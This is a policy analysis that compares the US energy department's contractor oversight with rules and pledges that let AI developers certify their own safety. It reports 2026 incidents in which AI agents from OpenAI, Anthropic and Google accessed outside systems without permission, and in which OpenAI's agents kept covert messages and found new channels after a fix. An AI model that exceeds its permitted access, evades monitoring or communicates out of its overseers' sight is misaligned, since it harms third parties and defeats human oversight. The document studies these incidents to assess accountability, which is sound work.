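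The two oversight orders came out of a larger rewrite. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) found that the office had cut more than 750 pages from its orders, about two-thirds of the total, and raised the radiation exposure that triggers an accident investigation. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026), which appeared when the department published the new rules, reported that ten reactor companies had received them before the public knew about them. An executive order had called for three test reactors to be running by July 4, 2026. The department argued that removing unnecessary rules would help innovation "without jeopardizing safety." Christopher Hanson, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told NPR that relaxing standards in secret would not earn the public trust that nuclear power needs.

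The office changed its oversight rules less than that rewriting might suggest. The Department of Energy's policy still expects self-assessments, independent reviews and checks that corrections work, much as DOE (2016) did for the whole department. Its order on line oversight keeps the six elements of an assurance system. Federal officials must still write plans for their own assessments, maintain technical knowledge of the site and evaluate the contractor's system.

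The office weakened one check by letting contractors choose whether to submit their assurance systems for review. It also dropped the Central Technical Authorities' reviews of whether there are enough qualified staff for nuclear safety. The timing is bad because the department has fewer staff and the office is authorizing new kinds of reactor.

The office's order is in some ways stronger on independent inspection than the department's newer one. The table compares both with the version that the department replaced in August 2026.

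| Check | Order 227.1A (2015 to August 2026) | Order 227.1B (from August 2026) | Nuclear Energy order (from August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics the contractor has recently assessed | No ban | No duplication within the 24-month window | No ban |
| Verifying that corrections worked | Required for selected findings | Not required | Required for selected findings |
| Reviewing correction plans | When inspectors choose, or on request | Only on request | When inspectors choose, or on request |
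| Security tests beyond the expected threat | Expressly allowed | No longer expressly allowed | Not mentioned |
| Federal manager's report after a warning of imminent danger | Within 10 working days, to the program head and the inspectors | Within 5 working days, to the program head | Within 10 working days, to the program head and the inspectors |
| Who decides on exemptions | The department's directives process | The department's directives process | A Nuclear Energy safety official, within 14 days |

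On paper, inspectors must follow up on selected findings at Idaho but no longer have to at Los Alamos, which handles plutonium. The difference looks like an accident of timing, since the Department of Energy wrote the Nuclear Energy order when 227.1A was still in force. The office may yet revise the order to match.

The exemption rule is the weakest part of the Nuclear Energy order. The office that wants the reactors built can decide whether a facility is exempt from independent inspection, and its official has two weeks to answer each complete request. An exemption may be harmless for a small facility with little radioactive material, but someone outside the office would be better placed to decide that.

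### Other checks and the people to carry them out

Several other checks are changing at the same time. In *Efforts to Streamline Project Management at National Laboratories and Nuclear Sites* (2026), GAO reported that the Secretary had directed that independent reviews of construction projects costing $300 million to $1 billion be limited to particular decision points. The revision of Order 413.3 was on hold in March, but Fermilab added a new version, 413.3C, to its contract on August 18.

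On the same day, Fermilab removed eight orders from its contract. Two concerned reports of accidents and other abnormal events, which the department could use to compare sites. Another gave employees a formal way to dispute a technical safety decision. The contract still includes the department's order on employee concerns, and other clauses may cover some of the reporting.

The department wrote its August directives with help from laboratory leaders, so contractors had a say in rules about their own work. The Safety Board, which checks that work, complained that it could not see drafts. In March 2026, it had asked to take part through the department's usual process for commenting on drafts (DNFSB 2026). Contractors can give valuable advice on whether a rule is practical, but the department would also have benefited from hearing what the rule had helped inspectors find.

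All these changes depend on federal staff to oversee whatever remains, and there are fewer of them. Cary's *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff*, a newspaper account of a GAO report, reports that the number of federal employees at Hanford, the largest cleanup site, fell from 305 to 209 in fiscal 2025. By those counts the loss was about 31 percent, not the 37 percent in the headline. That leaves about one federal employee for every 60 people who work there. The site lost 29 engineers and scientists whom GAO considered critical to its mission. Some project directors need up to ten years to qualify, so new hires cannot quickly replace them.

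GAO was especially concerned about 59 vacant positions across the cleanup program because they are key to safety. Officials said no work had yet stopped for lack of staff. The department had coped partly by moving some federal duties to the site contractors while it had fewer people to check them.

The imbalance grew during the federal shutdown of fiscal 2026, when NNSA furloughed most of its federal staff, for the first time in recent history, while its contractors continued nuclear operations. The Safety Board's inspectors kept working, as the Board noted in an April letter to the Secretary on the lessons of the shutdown (DNFSB, 2026). For those weeks, the Board, a small agency without a quorum, provided much of the outside oversight of the weapons sites.

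## Rules and proposals that let AI developers certify their own compliance

An official who wants to know whether an AI developer follows a safety rule has to start from what the developer writes about itself, because governments do not own the companies that build the most capable models and have no field offices inside them. The rules differ in who judges compliance and who can check that judgment. Some leave the judgment to the developer alone, some let the developer judge but allow a regulator to investigate, and others bring in a private auditor or a government body.

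California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers," whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The laws address catastrophic risk, which Illinois defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident has to involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

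### The developer alone

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework before any law required such safety frameworks. Each framework describes the dangerous abilities the company tests for, the results that would cross a threshold, and the safeguards it would then add. The company runs the tests, sometimes with outside help, decides whether the model crossed a threshold, and publishes its reasons.

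The company can also rewrite the framework that readers use to judge its conduct. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing Risk Reports but dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

A false claim in a voluntary document may still be unlawful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive business practices, opened an investigation of several leading AI companies in 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts' briefing *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The firm expects the commission to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. The FTC can investigate statements that look wrong, but nobody has to confirm a framework before the company relies on it.

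The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February 2026 as SB 3444, would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms caused by its model if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Under the first route, a developer that was negligent but not reckless would have avoided liability partly because of documents it had written itself.

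### The developer, with a regulator able to look

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, lets many developers of "high-risk" systems sign a formal certificate for their own products. These systems include software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. They are usually built for a particular use, and most are not frontier models.

Under the EU AI Act's internal-control procedure, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, checks that its own quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then uses its technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the rules on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, puts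 the CE mark on the product, registers it in an EU database and keeps the documentation for ten years.

No authority reads the file before the software goes on sale. Afterward, national market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and training data, and can ask for the source code if other checks prove insufficient. They can order the company to correct or withdraw the software. A developer can also decide that its system falls outside the high-risk rules because, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task. It must document that decision, and an authority can overrule it.

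Developers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can use the internal-control route only if they have fully applied the EU's harmonized technical standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an outside organization that a government has approved to do such assessments, has to assess the system. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the existing approval process for those products instead. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no record yet of how well developers assess their own systems.

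General-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, come under separate rules, and their developers do not sign a declaration of conformity. They must write technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. If a model poses "systemic risk," which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice or by other adequate means.

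The Commission has stronger powers over these developers than American state officials have under their laws. It can demand documents. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. It can also require the developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. These enforcement powers began in August 2026. The developer still judges its own compliance first, but the Commission may repeat the test.

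California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect in January 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar apart from the Illinois audits. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments.

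The developer also sends assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents to the state. In California these go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. California generally allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, and its transparency report to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could truthfully report almost no outside involvement. The law gives California officials no specific right to test a model or inspect a developer's files to check whether a published summary is accurate. The attorney general can sue, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation, perhaps a report from an employee whom the law protects from retaliation.

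### A private auditor

Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. The law closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main addition is an annual audit, for which Latham & Watkins (2026) find "no analog" in either state.

Under SB 315, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027, and must publish a framework and retain an auditor from 2028. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before its audit duty begins. Law firms' summaries differ on when the law starts. Cooley (2026) gives January 1, 2028, and Latham & Watkins give January 1, 2027. Both dates appear in the enacted text.

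Summaries also differ on what the auditor examines. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations. The enacted text limits the audit to one section, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use, the audit itself and the ban on false statements. That section leaves out the duty to report incidents to the state within 72 hours and the protections for employees who report problems. The framework has to cover how the developer responds to incidents, so an auditor would probably look at some of this anyway.

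The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention staff interviews or model tests, so an auditor who wanted to conduct either would have to argue that it was needed for the audit.

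The auditor checks whether a developer keeps the promises in its framework. Whether those promises are adequate requires a separate judgment. If a developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and then releases one without the test, the auditor should report a material deviation, along with the developer's explanation and a recommendation. But if the developer runs the test with a threshold set so high that almost no model would cross it, the auditor could find that it followed its framework exactly, because the state does not set the thresholds.

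The auditor also has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. This could reveal problems that a check of published documents would miss, for example that the employee who approves releases works under a manager whose bonus depends on them.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Either office can ask for the report itself, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The officials who could act on the report may therefore see less than the auditor, who sees everything relevant.

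Illinois also lets a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's, if the state designates them as equivalent. The federal rules would need to require independent audits and incident reports of similar strength. The federal arrangements of 2026 probably would not qualify because they are voluntary.

Incident reports are another possible check on a developer's account of itself, but the definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that most near misses would go unreported to the state. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

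### Rules for the auditors themselves

On September 9, 2026, California enacted two laws that concern auditors more than developers. One of them, SB 813, has the state's Government Operations Agency set criteria for "independent verification organizations," auditors that the state recognizes as competent to assess AI risks. Under the chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to use one of these organizations or undergo an audit to operate in the state.

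GovBuddy's summary of the bill describes a state commission on AI standards, but legislators removed the commission before passing the bill. In the version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed, the commission would have written both minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards. Under the final law, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers existing standards when deciding whether to recognize the applicant. The agency must have its application requirements and criteria ready by January 2028, but the law sets no date for recognizing the first organization.

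A recognized organization reports to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, its funding and changes to its governance. It does not have to report what it found at any developer. The assessed company may pay it at market rates, but the payment terms cannot depend on the result.

Under an early version of SB 813, if somebody sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that a developer with a certified model took reasonable care until the injured person proved otherwise, according to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The final rule seems better while nobody knows how good the audits will be.

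The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must sign and date a report for the audited company. They cannot conduct an audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they cannot seek a job with the company while working on its audit. An earlier version also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterward, but the digest of the final law does not include that ban. Without it, auditors who hope to be hired by the company later have some reason to be lenient.

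### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On September 29, 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for hacking and for unintended access to technical systems.
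- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems.
- An outside auditor independently assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board reviews the internal and external audit reports and enforces corrections.

The accord adds an outside auditor's judgment to the developer's own, but the company hires the auditor and the board decides what to do with the report. Baker Botts mentions no duty to publish the report or show it to the government, and no formal enforcement mechanism. President Trump called the accord "morally binding." Baker Botts also reports that some commentators questioned how strict and clear the controls are.

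Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to embed third-party evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could watch tests as they happen, instead of reading about them later as an annual auditor does. Their usefulness would depend on whether they can choose what to examine and publish their findings without the company's approval.

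A 2026 investigation showed how hard it is for an outsider to work without the developer's help. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website, METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and a model from a family involved in the attack. An evaluator who depends on such credits might find it harder to investigate a company that refuses to supply them, though this does not mean METR's findings were wrong.

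### A government body

No American law discussed here requires a government body to judge a frontier model before its release. The nearest federal arrangement is an executive order, signed by Trump on June 2, 2026, that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before public release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the requested early access period is one month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

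Government testers could usefully contradict a developer's account, but they depend on the developer to offer the model. In a month, they can try known attacks and standard tests, but would have trouble studying behavior that only appears over long use.

Of these rules and proposals, the European Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose models comes closest to a compulsory government judgment. The Commission can use it to investigate, but a developer does not need its approval to release a model.

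### What a false statement can cost

California, New York and Illinois prohibit AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and prohibit large developers from making such statements about how they follow their own frameworks. Illinois excuses a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim could still be a violation.

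| Rule | Who can face a consequence | Largest consequence under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | A company that gives authorities misleading information | €7.5 million or 1 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU, general-purpose models | A developer that gives the Commission misleading information | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
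| California SB 53 | A large frontier developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | A large frontier developer | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | A large frontier developer | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813 | A verification organization | Loss of state recognition |
| California AB 1405 | An auditor | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |
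| White House accord | Nobody | None |

The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million for misleading the Commission. In Illinois, the same company would pay at most $1 million for a first violation, or roughly 0.01 percent of its revenue. The company might care more about the lawsuit and the publicity than the money. Only the attorney general can sue under the Illinois Act, not the people who were harmed.

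The Illinois bill, as passed by the Senate, also lets the attorney general seek a penalty when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. This gives the framework legal force, which the voluntary versions lack. It also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company that commits to stop a release if a particular test fails can be fined for going ahead, while a commitment to "consider appropriate measures" is very hard to break.

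### What companies had carried out by December 2026

Most of the outside checking has not happened yet. On December 3, 2026, administration officials set deadlines at a meeting with the companies that had signed the accord, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance.

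The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. In the meantime, an auditor can study a company's controls but cannot report whether they meet the standards. If the companies also write the standards, auditors will be checking companies against the companies' own idea of what is enough.

Of the state laws, only California's SB 53 already imposed its main duties on developers. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, a year before California's registry of auditors has to open. It is unclear whether either Anthropic or OpenAI had embedded an outside evaluator by December.

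The federal government could still change course. Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, and it is due to report about 120 days later. According to Baker Botts, it is considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was weighing whether to make the accord binding.

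### The arguments for letting developers judge

Trump described the accord as "tremendous self-policing," and his administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation to promote the domestic industry. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarizes the June order's goals as promoting innovation and reducing burdensome regulation. According to Baker Botts, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that form a "moat" against competitors. A large developer can easily afford an annual audit, but a small one may not be able to. Illinois avoids much of this problem by requiring audits only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

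Speed is a reasonable argument against long reviews before release, but a weaker one against the Illinois audit, which happens once a year and does not delay any model's release. Cutting early access from 90 days to a month shortens the wait for a release, but it also gives testers two-thirds less time.

Developers also know their models better than anyone else, and they have the staff and computers to test them. They do not necessarily conclude that they should be the only judges. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should come from democratic institutions, "informed by technical expertise and broad stakeholder input." Developers' technical advantage supports having them run most of the tests, but it does not rule out having someone else repeat a few.

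Confidentiality is a serious concern, because an auditor who leaked a model's weights or a method for making a weapon could cause the harm the law is meant to prevent. Illinois addresses this by letting developers keep the material on their premises and redact what they publish. This resolves most of the objection to letting an auditor in, but the public and the state learn less.

Governments may also lack the people to check compliance. In the preamble to the AI Act, EU legislators wrote that developers of most high-risk systems should assess them "under [their] own responsibility," at least in an initial phase, citing the current experience of professional certifiers as one reason. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) includes an estimate that an earlier version of the auditor program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to administer, which is a lot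 for a program that would not inspect any models. Illinois plans to recover its costs proportionally from large developers, so a shortage of public money need not rule out oversight, although hiring experts would still be hard.

The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. Legislators then moved its start date from 2027 to 2029 and made other changes before passing it.

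### The arguments for an outside audit

Supporters of audits mostly argue that companies should not be the only source of information about their own risks. Capitol News Illinois reported that when Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, he said the alternative was to "allow a handful of actors to evade accountability." He also blamed Congress and the president for not passing a similar law.

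Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, made the same complaint about Washington. He said in a statement from his office that the law would establish "independent, third-party evaluations" to help make sure the technology is safe. His office also calls the system voluntary, so the law can only make an evaluation easier to trust if a developer chooses to have one. Governor Gavin Newsom said the scale and consequences of AI "demand sustained action from every level of government," according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

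Cooley describes the Illinois audit as "a significant change from self-reported compliance", suggests that it may be the next phase of AI regulation, and compares it with the independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires of large online platforms. Whether the Illinois audit improves on self-reporting will depend on how many firms can do the work. An auditor needs people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the developers. If only a few firms qualify, a developer will have little choice of auditor, and an auditor that loses one client may lose a large part of its income.

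Some supporters also have an interest in the outcome. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations, as the source of the bill. Fathom's role is no reason to dismiss the idea, but a future auditing industry would gain from mandatory audits, which developers have an interest in avoiding.

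## Comparing AI self-certification with the energy department's system

AI developers and the energy department's contractors both write the first account of how safe their own work is. The department has more ways to check its contractors' accounts, although its officials have often failed to use them.

### The two systems part by part

The last column of the table combines the White House accord with the outside assessments that OpenAI arranged in November 2026.

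| | Energy department | EU rules for general-purpose models | California and New York | Illinois | White House accord and company pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges compliance first | Contractor | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who owns the facility | Government | Private company | Private company | Private company | Private company |
| Resident inspectors | Field office | None | None | None | Some outside assessors, by agreement with OpenAI |
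| Right to see internal data | Federal managers can see all assurance data | Commission can demand documents and access to the model | No specific right | Auditor sees relevant files; the state can get a redacted report | Whatever the company agrees to show |
| Duty to log and rank problems | Yes, including minor ones | Report serious incidents | Report critical incidents | Report critical incidents | Fix problems; no duty to rank them |
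| Pay tied to ratings | Part of the fee | No | No | No | No |
| Penalties | Lost fee, and fines for breaking safety rules | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for repeats in New York | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | None |
| Independent inspectorate | Enterprise Assessments | Commission can test models or appoint experts | None | Private auditor, paid by the developer | Private auditor, hired by the company |
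| Published audits | Many | Incident reports go to authorities, not the public | No audits required | Summary and redacted report, from 2028 | No duty to publish |

Government ownership explains much of the first column. The department's contracts give it the right to see a contractor's records, and it can replace a contractor that performs badly, as it did at Y-12. A government that oversees an AI developer has to obtain each of these rights by law or by agreement. But ownership also gives the department's line managers a stake in finishing the work they oversee, while a state attorney general has no stake in keeping a developer's training run on schedule.

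The closest equivalent to an energy department field office is OpenAI's agreement with four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI while it trains models. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended, much as a field office reviews a contractor's self-assessments.

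These assessors may see far more than California's officials can, but OpenAI chose them and sets the limits on their access. Inc. Russia (2026), a business magazine, reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property.

A regulator with no right to a company's data may know roughly how many incidents occurred but be unable to examine them. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law. According to the Bulgarian news report *Калифорния съди OpenAI*, Bonta said the company had admitted more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its models, but had not supplied the details his office needed to assess them. OpenAI replied that it had made serious and transparent efforts to understand and address the problem.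 If Bonta is right, California was in this position, whereas a federal official at Hanford could have opened the contractor's log and read the entries.

The American AI laws also require reports of only the most serious events, while a contractor must record even an overdue inspection of a lifting sling. The EU's code of practice covers more, with deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the deadlines run from the moment the developer becomes aware of the event. If a developer doesn't search its records and so never learns of an event, the deadline does not start.

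OpenAI has begun to go further on its own. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. This is a basic and useful part of an assurance system, but outsiders cannot yet tell how well staff use it.

No AI arrangement ties a developer's pay to a safety rating. This difference matters less because GAO found no sign that the department had cut cleanup contractors' fees for poor assurance work. The EU's fines for a large company could also be far larger than the department's penalties for a contractor.

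A bigger difference is in published audits. The department's inspectors published a count of the issues that nine contractors had mishandled, and none of the AI arrangements has yet produced a comparable one. The closest document is the 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face breach by the research firms METR and Redwood Research.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two firms to look only at events from July 7 to July 13. This left out warnings OpenAI received in May and June, and the agents' access to more of its internal systems on July 19. OpenAI disclosed both in its own report, but for those events readers have to rely on the company under review.

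### Who noticed the 2026 incidents first

Outside checks would matter less if developers reliably found their own problems. Four incidents in 2026, in which AI models accessed other organizations' systems without permission, are a rough test of whether developers do.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Weekend of July 11 | Hugging Face | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
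| Anthropic's models and three organizations | From April | Anthropic, searching old test records | July 24 | July 30 |
| OpenAI's agent and an Australian Medicare portal | June 19, Australian time | OpenAI, searching old records | By August 12 | Late September |
| Google's model and three companies | May | Irregular, a testing vendor | Late July | September 18 |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reconstructs OpenAI's side from a talk the company gave. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16 without realizing that its own agents were involved. On July 19 it identified an attack on its own systems.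 The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realized that the two attacks were one incident.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* points out that OpenAI publicly named its models on July 21, about ten days after the breach. OpenAI (2026) wrote in that announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The timeline supports this for the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI connected that activity to Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had stopped the attack and told the public.

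OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On July 4, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI deleted messages they had been leaving for one another and fixed the flaw they had used. By July 8 the agents had found another way to communicate.

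OpenAI's monitoring therefore worked, at least in part, but its staff ranked the alert too low and corrected a fault without removing its cause. The energy department's inspectors found contractors making both mistakes. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response."

Anthropic's case best supports self-assessment. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's announcement prompted the company to search its records. It started on July 23, searched 141,006 test runs and had found all three incidents by the next day. It tried to notify the affected organizations on July 27 but could reach only two, and it published its account on July 30. Neither organization it reached had noticed anything, so the incidents might otherwise have stayed unknown. But the earliest dated from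 April, and the records that revealed them had been available ever since. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its vendor could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

OpenAI took longer to find and report its agent's access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the access happened on June 19 and OpenAI had recorded it internally by August 12, up to 54 days later. OpenAI then waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

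The email came about 20 business days after OpenAI recorded the incident. The company has since set targets of 6 business days for publishing incidents that are ready for disclosure and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at an Australian parliamentary hearing on October 6. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he said the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information."

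Google learned of its incident in late July from Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests the security of AI systems. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google made sure the affected companies knew but thought a public announcement unnecessary because its model had done them no damage. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the incidents on September 18 and that The Wall Street Journal was the first to report them.

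So developers were the first to notice in two of the four cases, and in both they were searching old records because of the Hugging Face breach. The Irish Times reports that Irregular, too, told Google after learning about that breach. A security team at one affected company set off all the other discoveries. None of the developers found its incident through routine checks soon after it happened.

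Four cases are very few, and they overlap, since two happened in tests that Irregular ran or supplied. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular now describes its incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as a single issue. Constantin argues that this makes them more a failure to manage a supplier than four separate losses of control. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face breach as part of an internal test, so it seems to be a separate case.

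These are also only the incidents that someone found and that drew attention. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity," according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI's incident page listed 19 cases when Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) described it. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI identified or published them months later.

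The four cases do not show how often developers find their own problems first. A developer whose monitoring catches half of all such incidents would still miss two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5), so the two that outsiders noticed first are weak evidence of poor monitoring. There is stronger evidence that developers discover incidents late. They took between about nine days and three months to learn of these incidents, and OpenAI's longer list shows similar delays.

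### From the contractors' record to AI developers

An argument from the energy department's record to distrust of AI self-certification needs four premises:

- Contractors' self-assessments often missed or mishandled serious problems.
- The cause lay in self-assessment, and not only in poor federal oversight.
- AI developers assess themselves under similar conditions.
- AI developers face no stronger outside checks than contractors did.

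If all four hold, a developer's word deserves no more trust than a contractor's assurance system, and probably less.

The evidence about contractors comes mostly from weapons plants, cleanup sites and other high-hazard facilities, where auditors expected trouble. Even there, contractors found most of their recorded issues themselves and handled most of them acceptably. This evidence therefore doesn't show that self-assessment generally fails, or that a physics laboratory does as badly as a weapons plant.

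This selection matters less for frontier AI than for most other comparisons. The state laws concern catastrophes, so a plutonium facility is a better comparison than an average laboratory. Contractors also did worst on complex issues and near misses. The premise holds if limited to rare and serious problems.

The cause is harder to establish because the overseers were responsible for much of the failure. They did not use the evidence they had at Y-12, and they set no criteria at the cleanup sites. Some of the contractors might have done better under officials who knew what they wanted.

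The claim that self-assessment itself is unreliable is only partly true. The best evidence for it comes from Sandia, where managers missed most of the weaknesses that the laboratory's own safety staff found, though the staff's better tools may explain part of the gap.

That weakens the case against developers. But if the department's trouble came partly from overseers without criteria, an AI regulator or auditor without criteria is likely to have the same trouble. Illinois auditors will face this problem, since the state sets no thresholds.

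AI developers share the contractors' conflict of interest, but their self-assessment should be easier in one way, because an AI agent's test run usually leaves a written record of what it did, while a crane lift that nobody watches leaves little evidence. Anthropic needed about a day to find three incidents among 141,006 runs, and an outside checker with the same records could repeat the search with little effort. The developers' main failure was not searching their records until Hugging Face gave them a reason to.

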